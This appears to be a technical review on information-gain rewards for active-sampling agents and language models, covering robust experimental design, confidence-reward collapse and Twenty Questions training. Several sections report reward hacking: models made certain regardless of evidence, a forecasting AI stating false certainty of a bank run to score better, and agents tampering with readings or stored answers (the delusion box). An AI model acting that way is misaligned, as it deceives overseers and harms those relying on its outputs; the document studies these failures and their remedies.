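A single α for the whole model does not solve the two-sensor problem. With α = 0.056, the lowest value in their main experiments, the agent expects to gain 0.10 nats from the honest sensor and 0.94 from the damaged one. No value of α reverses this order, because the agent still believes that the damaged sensor is more precise. The weaker update lowers the expected CRPS from 11.3 to 8.5 metres, but this is still worse than the prior. Setting α to 1/225 for the damaged sensor alone would correct the error completely, but the designer would first have to suspect that sensor.

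The method suits faults that affect all readings. Abdulsamad and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated experiments of two kinds. Some fitted a straight line to data with more extreme errors than the model assumed, and the others compared success rates in an A/B test whose results varied more than the model allowed. In both kinds, the ordinary posterior was severely overconfident, and lowering α improved its calibration. The ordinary information gains looked larger only because the agent calculated them from its own wrong model.

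The estimates improved less consistently. With the best design for each α, the typical error in the A/B test fell from 0.106 at α = 1 to 0.071 at α = 0.115, then rose to 0.075 at α = 0.056. For the straight line, it fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. The robust design can also be unsuited to the experiment's purpose. In an A/B test with 100 participants, the lowest error came from assigning all of them to one option, which leaves the agent with only its prior about the other option.

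#### Discounting suspicious readings

When only a few readings are wildly wrong, the remedy should be more selective. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the probability of a reading with exp(−ω × loss). The loss measures how badly a value of θ fits the reading, and the learning rate ω sets how strongly the data affect the belief. Their preferred loss gives less weight to readings far from the agent's predictions. They also change the expected information gain so that readings the agent would regard as contaminated count for less when it chooses a measurement.

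In one test, an agent had 30 measurements to locate two sources. With clean data, the ordinary and robust methods performed about equally well. When some readings were corrupted, the ordinary method explored poorly and failed to locate both sources, while the robust method found them. Using the robust method both to choose measurements and to update on them gave better predictions than using it only to update on measurements chosen by ordinary information gain.

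Barlas and colleagues ran a test in which the agent chose five times at which to measure the concentration of a drug in patients. They set ω to 0.2 because half the readings could be outliers. The robust method predicted best when the data contained outliers or the noise model was wrong, and R-IDeA did much worse than the other methods in both of those cases. When the model was correct, however, the robust method learned more slowly than ordinary Bayesian design.

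Lowering ω without changing the loss is equivalent to lowering α in the update. In the drug test, this made predictions worse as faulty data accumulated, probably because 0.2 was a poor setting for that loss. Barlas and colleagues used a different ω for each problem, from 0.2 to 1. Most methods for choosing ω require existing data, which an agent does not have before its first measurement.

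## When the agent can change its own belief or the thing it measures

So far, the agent has chosen only its measurements. A fixed procedure has turned the readings into a belief, and the agent's actions have not changed θ*. An agent that can directly alter its belief or θ* can earn more reward without learning anything.

### Rewarding a belief for its own certainty

A neural network can hold the belief instead of a particle filter. Suppose the network takes in a drone's readings and outputs a probability p that a leak is large. The designer trains it on negative entropy, the same reward that trains the policy. Training moves p in whichever direction raises the reward, and the slope of the reward is

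d(−H)/dp = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The slope is positive when p is above 50% and negative when p is below 50%, so training pushes every belief towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer, regardless of the readings. A network that always outputs 100% gets the highest possible reward on every flight.

When the reward is KL divergence, the network earns most by being certain of the answer with the lower prior probability. If the prior gives the large leak 80%, certainty of a large leak earns ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, and certainty of a small one earns ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats.

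Strictly proper scores that use θ* do not have this problem, because their average is best at the correct probability.

### Language models trained on their own confidence

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution, so the same network produces both the answer and the confidence in it. Developers usually train these models on mathematics by rewarding answers that match a known solution. Several groups have tried rewarding confidence instead, which doesn't require known solutions. The models take no measurements during this training, so any improvement has to come from knowledge they already have.

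In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a reward called self-certainty. It is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's distribution at each token, averaged over the whole text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and training made the more self-certain ones more likely. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that from other rewards on two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

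| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Matching the known solution | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Matching the model's most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as using known solutions in mathematics, and better in programming. A smaller model that at first tended to repeat itself improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K.

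These gains do not last if training continues. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, using the reward for matching the most common answer. The training objective includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83%, 93% and 97% in four rounds. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the most common answer's probability approaches 100% if it stays the most common and every update makes it more likely.

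They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on a large set of mathematics problems. At first, rewarding agreement worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, the agreement reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five confidence or agreement rewards and tuned settings such as the batch size and the number of sampled answers. Nearly every configuration eventually deteriorated, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the data.

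The way a model failed depended on the reward:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and a hundred have 0.003%.
- Rewarding low average entropy per token led to repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with confidence. Adding 50 perfectly predictable tokens to 50 uncertain ones halves the average entropy.
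- Self-certainty and agreement deteriorated most slowly.

To test whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues also trained the model on one problem at a time, using an entropy reward. In 22 of 25 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. However, training on a problem where the model's most confident answer was usually wrong could still help with other problems. In six such runs, the model learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Confidence can therefore be a useful training signal on problems where confident answers tend to be correct. He and colleagues recommend it mainly for brief training on small sets of problems, where they did not see a collapse.

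### Preventing the collapse

The training objective can include a term that spreads probability over more answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong this term has to be. In their simplest model, a problem has n possible answers, and each answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. A term of strength c pulls all the probabilities towards 1/n.

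If c is below 1/n, the answer that was most likely at the start almost always ends up with most of the probability. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the model ends up giving every answer the same probability. Between these limits, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. For ten answers, the limits are 0.10 and 0.28, and with c = 0.05 the winning answer ends up with 95% of the probability.

The earlier the term is applied, the weaker it can be. If the leading answer has 20% of the probability and the other nine share the rest equally, c must be above 0.18 to prevent a takeover. If the leader already has 30%, c must be above 0.23. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's answers more varied, changes only how fast the collapse happens.

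None of this makes the model's confidence match the evidence. In the simple model, training ends with either one dominant answer or all answers equally likely. Hwang and Hwang also prove that a term that treats all answers alike preserves their ranking, so it cannot correct a wrong majority answer. In a test on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct, but it lowered the accuracy of a single sample compared with training without the bonus.

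### Keeping the belief separate from the reward

A more direct remedy is to stop the reward from changing the belief model. The designer can compute beliefs with Bayes' rule, or train a network on simulated cases with known answers and then freeze it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the policy, so the agent can no longer earn reward by declaring itself certain and has to find readings that reduce uncertainty under the fixed model.

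The belief model can also keep learning during training, as long as it has its own objective, as the answer-predicting network of Satsangi and colleagues does. A fixed or separately trained model can still be overconfident about some readings, and a policy can learn to seek out those readings, as with the damaged sensor.

He et al. favour rewarding language models based on a check outside the model. A computer can run a program on test cases or check a proposed integral numerically, even if the solution was hard to find. These checks do not become easier to pass as the model becomes more confident.

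### Surprise, noise and information

An agent with a fixed belief model can still waste its time if the designer rewards surprise. The surprise of a reading y is −ln p(y | b, a), where p(y | b, a) is the probability that the agent gave the reading in advance. KL divergence sometimes goes by the name "Bayesian surprise", but it measures how much the belief about θ changes. The two are related on average:

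average surprise = expected information gain + average entropy of the noise

The noise term is the uncertainty about the reading that would remain even if the agent knew θ. The table compares three things a drone could observe when it thinks a large leak and a small leak are equally likely. All values are in nats.

| Observation | Average surprise | Information about the leak | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
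| A screen showing one of 16 symbols at random | 2.77 | 0 | 2.77 |
| A sensor that indicates the right size 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| A sensor that is always right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprise watches the screen for the whole flight and has no preference between the two sensors. An agent rewarded for information about the leak picks the perfect sensor and ignores the screen.

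Researchers have studied this difference in idealised agents that set out to learn how their whole environment works. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), proposed the first of these as an agent that needs no teacher to supply rewards. Such an agent considers many possible environments and holds a belief w about which of them is real. Let ξ(h) be the probability of the agent's history h of actions and observations, averaged over the environments with the weights w. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), compare three versions:

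| Agent | Utility |
|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(h) |
| Shannon | −ln ξ(h) |
| KL | Entropy of w before the latest observation minus its entropy afterwards |

The Square and Shannon agents seek observations they considered improbable. If none of the possible environments contains noise, an observation can be improbable only because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that seeking entropy and seeking information are then the same. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states that both strategies eventually become optimal in every computable noise-free environment. In other environments, noise can distract the entropy-seeking agent.

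*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) presents the KL agent, which is designed for noisy environments. The paper shows that the agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that would trap it permanently. The agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which suggests that it learns how the environment works and not only what follows from its own actions.

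Aslanides and colleagues tested all three agents in a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. One cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward at random 75% of the time. In the simpler version, the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location. Once they had found it, the Square and Shannon agents stayed there, because its rewards were the only unpredictable events left. Each outcome carries 0.56 nats of surprise on average, however long the agent stays. The KL agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random, so it explored slightly more of the maze than the other two.

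In a harder version, the agents also had to learn the layout. All three explored more, and the KL agent was well ahead of the others. In one run, it passed the dispenser early and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. Apart from that single run, the results are averages over 50 runs with agents that planned only six steps ahead, so they illustrate the theory without testing it in a realistic setting.

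*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) describes the same problem with rewards for prediction error, which can keep an agent in a noisy area that it already understands. The paper proves that information-gain rewards fall to zero as the agent becomes certain about how its environment behaves.

An agent can still earn some information reward from noise if the noise's properties are unknown and the designer includes them in the target quantity. Suppose an agent considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. The first toss provides 0.19 nats of information about the bias on average, but after 100 tosses another one provides only about 0.005. If the coin is fair, a reward for surprise would stay at about 0.69 nats per toss.

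The protection also depends on a correct measurement model, since a drone that trusts a broken sensor earns KL rewards from random readings.

### Changing the target quantity

Some agents can act on the quantity they are supposed to measure. Suppose a leak of 1 or 4 kilograms per hour is equally likely, and a drone can either take a reading that is right 80% of the time or close the valve. The result depends on whether the designer defines the target as the leak rate at the end of the flight or at the start:

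| Action | Expected CRPS, rate at the end (kg/h) | Entropy, rate at the end (nats) | Expected CRPS, rate at the start (kg/h) | Entropy, rate at the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a reading | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Close the valve | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

If the target is the leak rate at the end, closing the valve earns the drone the best possible score under both rewards, because it then knows the rate is zero. Knowing θ* does not help the designer, since the drone's belief is correct. Defining the target as the leak rate at the start removes the incentive to close the valve, because doing so no longer reveals the answer.

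An agent can also change an outcome by announcing a forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. If the AI states a probability p, the actual probability becomes

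f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is honest here if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have reacted to it. The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives the expected Brier penalty for each of them and for a claim of certainty.

| Forecast of a bank run | Actual probability | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
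| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best Brier score by announcing that a run is certain, which is false and harms the bank. Even among the honest forecasts, the one that leaves the bank safe does not score better than the others.

This happens because the forecast c now affects both parts of the expected penalty, the generalised entropy as well as the divergence:

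expected penalty = H_S(f(c)) + D_S(f(c), c)

A forecaster who can influence the outcome can lower its entropy by making it more predictable. Slightly exaggerating an honest forecast barely increases the divergence but can noticeably reduce the entropy. For example, suppose that stating a forecast p makes the actual probability 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8). The honest forecast is 80%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.160. Stating 90% raises the actual probability to 82% and lowers the expected penalty to 0.154.

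Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score can reward a dishonest forecast, even when there is exactly one honest forecast. They also tested the Brier score in 948 randomly generated problems with five outcomes each. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

### Remedies for forecasts with influence

If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a proper score can make the error as small as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such scores have to penalise the same mistake very differently at different probabilities. Suppose the actual probability can change by as much as the forecast does, and the designer wants an error below 0.01. The score they construct then penalises a small mistake near 67% about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. They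 also prove that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. Chan (2022) also constructs scores that discourage manipulation of yes-or-no outcomes, using a model that includes audits, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

Another approach changes the training instead of the score. The designer lets people react to a forecast, treats the resulting probability as fixed, and trains the forecaster to match it. In the example with one honest forecast, a forecaster that starts at 50% moves to 74%, then 78.8%, then 79.8%, and approaches 80%. In the bank example, the forecaster ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. The forecaster becomes honest and gains nothing by steering the outcome, but its starting point can still determine whether the bank is safe.

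Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, first ask whether an honest forecast exists. If a forecast of many COVID-19 cases always leads to social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few cases never does, both forecasts are wrong. A forecaster can instead predict the number of cases with distancing and the number without it. These conditional forecasts can be correct if the forecast affects cases only through the decision about distancing, and nothing else affects both that decision and the number of cases.

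Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can fail even then. One of their solutions is to score only the divergence between the forecast and the actual probability. For a yes-or-no event with a stated probability p, a designer can do this with two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, observed under the same forecast. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals, on average, the squared difference between p and the actual probability. The designer could get both outcomes by running a simulator twice.

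This solution does not suit an active-sampling agent. Removing the entropy removes the incentive to make the outcome predictable, but also the reward for gathering information. An agent that never takes a measurement and reports a correct prior would get a perfect score. It is safer to keep the ordinary score and define the target so that the agent cannot influence it.

### Choosing an easy target

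If an agent can choose which quantity to estimate, it can choose one it already knows. Suppose the standard deviation of its belief is 0.1 kilograms per hour for leak A and 10 for leak B, and a measurement would halve either. The expected CRPS after the measurement is 0.028 for A and 2.8 for B, so an agent rewarded for its final score chooses A. A reward equal to negative posterior entropy also favours A. Rewarding the improvement in CRPS favours B, which improves by 2.8. Entropy reduction is 0.69 nats for both.

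A similar problem arises when someone uses forecasts to choose an option and can score only the forecast for that option. Suppose an operator must choose between a repair that works 80% of the time and one that never works. An honest adviser would recommend the first and expect a Brier penalty of 0.16. If the adviser instead forecasts a 0% chance of success for the first repair and 1% for the second, the operator chooses the useless repair and the penalty is only 0.0001.

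One solution is to pay the adviser mainly for how well the chosen repair works. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score to this payment also rewards accurate probabilities. Another solution is for the decision-maker to choose partly at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. Oesterheld and colleagues attribute this idea to Chen and colleagues (2014).

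Some language-model systems use one model to write problems and another to solve them. R-Zero, one such system described by He and colleagues, rewards the writer for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident. This reward discourages easy problems, but an ambiguous question or a request to guess a coin toss could also produce 50% confidence without teaching the solver anything.

### Tampering with the readings or the recorded answer

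A program that computes a truth-based reward uses a stored value of θ*. If an agent could overwrite that value with its own estimate, it would get a perfect CRPS every time. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study a general form of this problem. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes, and ask which of four agents would use it:

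| Agent | Source of utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A reward signal in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently |

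The reinforcement learning agent starts using the box once it is sufficiently sure that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1 without the box, it needs to assign a probability above two thirds to the box's existence. The prediction-seeking agent shows that a score based on real accuracy gives no protection if the agent controls what it has to predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid the box, because observations it wrote itself reveal nothing more about the outside world. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Their analysis considers only environments without noise. The agent has the same utility as the Square agent, which stayed at the random dispenser, so it could still be drawn to noise in other settings.

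An ordinary information reward lacks this protection if the belief model does not allow for fake readings. Suppose a drone could replay one reading ten times and its particle filter treated the copies as independent measurements. If the readings outweighed the prior, the standard deviation would fall to about a third of its value after a single reading, and the drone would receive an extra 1.15 nats of reward for no new information. To prevent this, the measurement model has to include the possibility that the drone produced the reading itself.

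*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining an agent's utility on its model of the environment instead of its raw observations. An agent that wants the leak to stop would gain nothing from a false reading of zero, because its model would still contain the leak. This works only if the model is accurate. The paper argues that an inaccurate model would cause simpler and more serious failures anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

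A designer can also keep the true value out of the agent's reach, as the organisers of the French methane tests did with the metered rates. A simulator can do the same by storing θ* where no action can change it.

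## Training language models to ask informative questions

A language model can gather information by asking questions. Researchers usually study this with Twenty Questions, a game in which one player thinks of an item, such as an animal, and the other tries to identify it by asking at most 20 yes-or-no questions.

In the measurement loop, the game's hidden item is the target quantity θ, a question is a measurement, and the answer is the observation. A drone's designer can take the measurement model from physics, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a player answers "yes" when asked whether a wombat is cute, and nobody can list every possible question. Language models can estimate such probabilities and generate questions. The methods below differ mainly in where the belief comes from and whether the reward uses the hidden item.

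Because there are only a few possible answers, the expected information gain is easiest to calculate as the entropy of the answer minus the entropy due to noise, which would remain even if the item were known.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, illustrate this with a hidden celebrity who is a man born in the twentieth century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 bits would remain if the celebrity's identity were known, so the question provides 0.80 bits of information on average. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as hard to predict, at 0.89 bits, but knowing his identity would still leave 0.88 bits, so asking about it provides only 0.01 bits on average.

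### Taking the belief from the model itself

BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, needs no training. Before each question, a program takes four steps:

1. It asks the language model for a varied list of items that fit the answers so far.
2. It has the model check each item against every earlier answer, discards those that conflict, and gives the rest equal probability.
3. It asks the model for a set of candidate questions.
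4. It calculates the expected information gain of each question from the model's answer probabilities, and asks the best one.

Across six language models and three categories of item, this raised the success rate by 16 to 72 percentage points in all 18 combinations, compared with simply asking the model for a good question. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, along with results for versions that change one part of the method.

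| Method | Animals | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a question | 45% | 45% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% |
| BED-LLM, but asking the question with the least predictable answer | 88% | 64% |
| BED-LLM, but letting the model pick the most informative question | 70% | 50% |

The check matters most for animals. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often proposed items that contradicted earlier answers, and became confident too soon. The fourth row has the same flaw as a reward for surprise, because it treats noise in the answers as information.

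BED-LLM repeats all this work for every question. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to ask informative questions directly, which made a game 25 to 36 times faster. During training, the model writes eight questions for the same point in a game, and those with above-average rewards are made more likely.

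Hartmann and colleagues use a reward with two parts. The first is label-free. It is the expected information gain, which the program calculates from the model's own list of items and answer probabilities, as in BED-LLM. The second part gives 5 points for naming the hidden item and −1 for any other question, averaged over three turns with later turns counting slightly less. This part is truth-based, because only someone who knows the item can confirm a guess. The model rarely guessed at first, so they used only the second part for the first half of training.

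They tested two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on 100 animals and 100 plants, neither of which were categories used in training:

| Model and category | Before training | After training | BED-LLM, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14 billion parameters, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

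Training helped the smaller model much more than the larger one. Hartmann and colleagues did not train models on each part of the reward separately, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from rewarding information.

BED-LLM also did much worse here than in the original tests, where a model with 8 billion parameters identified 63% of the same 100 animals. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Choudhury and colleagues counted the model's best guess after the last answer, while Hartmann and colleagues required the model to name the animal in one of its 20 questions.

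Another drawback of a reward based on the model's own beliefs is that the same question can earn a different reward later in training, because training changes the model's list of items and its answer probabilities. Nothing keeps these beliefs accurate, although the algorithm does not push them directly towards certainty, as it would in a network trained on its own negative entropy.

### A fixed set of animals and an outside judge

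In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) keep the belief separate from the model being trained. They fix a set of 200 animals in advance and give each the same prior probability. The judge is GPT-5, a much larger model, which estimates the probability of the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" for every animal and question. A program then uses Bayes' rule to compute the belief, multiplying these probabilities over the questions asked so far.

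The policy is Gemma-4-E4B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it asks a question. It is trained on 1,200 unfinished games played by GPT-5, in which the hidden items were 100 of the 200 animals. For each unfinished game, the policy writes eight pieces of reasoning, each followed by a question. The reward for a question also trains the reasoning before it. After training, the policy chooses its questions without the list of animals or the judge.

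The main reward is the expected information gain of the next question, which the program can calculate without an answer to that question. The hidden animal therefore affects which positions appear in training, but not the reward for a question at a given position.

The trained policy solved more games than the untrained model in all four categories tested: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. It identified 43.3% of the animals, 40.7% of the plants and 17.3% of the celebrities. The animals in the test were never hidden items in training, but they were among the 200 used to calculate the reward. The other three categories are a stricter test because none of their items were used in training.

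The untrained model's solve rate fell in every category when it wrote out its reasoning. A policy trained to ask questions without reasoning improved on animals, celebrities and countries but got worse on plants.

Kriz and colleagues also compared their policy with BED-LLM and with Hartmann and colleagues' method, which they trained without the points for correct guesses. Their policy did better than both on animals, plants and countries. On celebrities, it did about as well as Hartmann and colleagues' method when that model was allowed to reason during the test. Kriz and colleagues' policy took 39 seconds per game, while BED-LLM took about 40 minutes. These results favour an outside belief, but GPT-5 is a far stronger model than the policy, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of a fixed judge from that of a stronger one.

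### Realised and expected information rewards

Kriz and colleagues also tested a truth-based version of the reward. If the hidden animal is θ* and the answer to question x is y, the realised reward is

realised reward = ln [p(y | θ*, x) / p(y | b, x)]

The numerator is the probability of the answer for the hidden animal, and the denominator is the answer's average probability under the current belief b. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the hidden animal's new probability divided by its old one. The realised reward is therefore the change in the log score, which Shen and colleagues used for sensors.

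The expected reward averages this quantity over all the animals and answers:

expected reward = Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_y p(y | θ, x) ln [p(y | θ, x) / p(y | b, x)]

With 200 animals and three answers, the sum has 600 terms, so a computer can compute it exactly. If the hidden animals and the answers occur with the probabilities given by the belief and the judge, the average realised reward equals the expected reward.

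Suppose that all 200 animals are equally probable and that the answers are always clear. One question divides the animals into two groups of 100, and a narrower one picks out only 20.

| Question | Realised reward if "yes" | Realised reward if "no" | Expected reward | Standard deviation of the realised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True of 100 animals | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| True of 20 animals | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

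All values are in nats. If the hidden animal is one of the 20, the narrow question's realised reward is more than three times the balanced question's, but on average it is only half as large. The algorithm would need about 170 games to estimate the narrow question's average realised reward with a standard error of 0.05. The expected reward requires no repeated games and is always higher for the balanced question.

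A realised reward can also be negative, although the expected reward never is. For example, if the answer to a question is usually "yes" for the right animal but this time is "no", the answer lowers that animal's probability.

The two rewards are no longer equal on average if the hidden animals are not typical of the set. Kriz and colleagues show that the average realised reward is then the information gain for the animals actually used, plus the KL divergence between the distribution of answers for those animals and the distribution the belief predicts. For example, a question might be true of 25% of the 200 animals but 40% of the 100 hidden ones. At the start of a game, its average realised reward is 0.73 nats, compared with 0.69 for a question that splits both groups in half. The lopsided question's average is higher partly because the belief predicts its answers badly. Its expected reward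 is 0.56 nats, which is lower than the balanced question's 0.69.

Kriz and colleagues trained two policies on the same positions with the same 200 animals, one on the expected reward and the other on the realised reward. The expected-reward policy did better on animals, plants and countries. On animals, it solved 43.3% of games and gained 0.330 nats per question, compared with 34.0% and 0.290 for the realised-reward policy. On celebrities, the realised-reward policy did better, solving 23.3% of games compared with 17.3%.

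Each of these solve rates comes from 150 games, so the gap on animals is about 1.7 standard errors and the gap on celebrities about 1.3. Also, only one policy was trained and tested for each reward. The results suggest that the expected reward works better, but they are not conclusive. Lower variance is a plausible reason for its advantage, but Kriz and colleagues do not claim it is the only one. Since only half of the animals served as hidden items, the mismatch in averages could also have contributed.

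### A set that contains only mammals

The quality of an expected reward depends on the set of items used to compute it. Kriz and colleagues trained one policy on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals, but told both that the category was "animals". "Is it a mammal?" is an excellent first question about animals, but it earns almost nothing when the set contains only mammals, because the answer is always "yes".

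| Set used in training | Information per question on animals (nats) | Animals identified |
|---|---|---|
| 200 varied animals | 0.330 | 43.3% |
| 100 varied animals | 0.330 | 41.3% |
| 100 mammals | 0.245 | 16.7% |

The policy trained on mammals did worse than the untrained model when the hidden animal was not a mammal. It did worse than the policy trained on varied animals even when the hidden animal was a mammal. Kriz and colleagues suggest that training on varied animals teaches the policy about more kinds of features, which also help to tell mammals apart.

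This is a misspecified prior, and switching to the realised reward would not have corrected it. The hidden animals in training were mammals too, so a "yes" to "Is it a mammal?" would still have earned almost no reward. A truth-based reward can only correct errors that show up in the training cases, so it also could not correct for a sensor fault that a simulator omits.

The size of the set affected results less on animals than on other categories. Doubling it from 100 to 200 varied animals raised the share of plants identified from 28.0% to 40.7%.

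### Questions that prepare for later questions

The information rewards described so far count only the information gained from the next question. Kriz and colleagues also trained policies whose reward included a discounted share of the expected gain from the question after that. The clearest experiment used an artificial diagnosis game and set that share at 90%. The game has 32 diseases and 24 diagnostic tests in three groups of eight, and only one group works for any given patient. A further test identifies the working group but gives no information about the disease, so its one-step reward is zero.

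With the two-step reward, the policy learned to use that test first. After one test, it could identify 3.1% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the one-step policy, but after five tests it could identify 75.0%, compared with 30.2%.

The benefit was much smaller in Twenty Questions, where the share was 50%. Over three questions, the two-step policy gained about 0.012 nats more per question than the one-step policy, compared with about 0.33 nats for a typical question. Good questions about animals usually provide information immediately, so there is less need to prepare for them.

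### From animals to patients

Kriz and colleagues then tested whether this training helps with medical questions. They trained a separate policy on guessing games with 50 diseases each from dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology, and tested it on MediQ, a collection of medical cases in which a doctor starts with partial information and has to choose one of four answers.

The policy asked five questions in each case. GPT-5 answered them from the patient's record, and a separate copy of GPT-5 then gave a probability for each of the four diagnoses. The table shows the Brier score summed over the four diagnoses. Lower is better, and a forecast of 25% for each diagnosis scores 0.75.

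| Cases | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology (95) | Accuracy | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| | Probability given to the right answer | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| | Brier score | 0.165 | 0.120 |
| Other specialties (92) | Accuracy | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| | Probability given to the right answer | 72.8% | 78.1% |
| | Brier score | 0.227 | 0.157 |

None of the correct dermatology diagnoses was among the 50 skin diseases used in training, and the policy was not trained on the other specialties, such as psychiatry and cardiology. A label-free reward therefore improved a score based on the true diagnoses, even on unfamiliar cases. The accuracy gains were small in absolute terms, with four more correct diagnoses in dermatology and five in the other specialties. GPT-5 was also the judge in training, so the policy may have learned to ask questions that suit GPT-5 in particular.

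Hartmann and colleagues also tested their models on MediQ, but the models had no medical training. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one. In their version of the test, the trained model itself had to decide when to stop asking and what to answer, so their scores are hard to compare with those of Kriz and colleagues.

### Rewarding belief in the true item

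Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, also use the model's own belief, but score it against the hidden word. After each answer, they measure the probability bₜ(θ*) that the model gives to the hidden word when completing the phrase "Is the secret". The reward for a turn is

outcome reward + 0.1 × max(0, ln bₜ₊₁(θ*) − ln bₜ(θ*)) − penalties

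The outcome reward is for finding the word, and the penalties discourage repeated questions, wrong formatting and long games. Auzina and colleagues call the middle term intrinsic because the probabilities come from the model itself. It is still truth-based, because the program must be given the correct word to look up that word's probability. Auzina and colleagues note that the method works only where the correct answer is available in training.

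The middle term resembles the realised reward of Kriz and colleagues, but its probabilities come from the model being trained, without an outside judge or Bayes' rule. It also ignores any fall in the hidden word's probability, so it is no longer a proper score. Suppose an answer contains no information but shifts the model's probability for the hidden word from 50% to either 60% or 40%, with equal chance. The change in log score averages −0.02, a slight penalty for the shift. Counting falls as zero raises the average to +0.09, so the model is rewarded for an uninformative answer.

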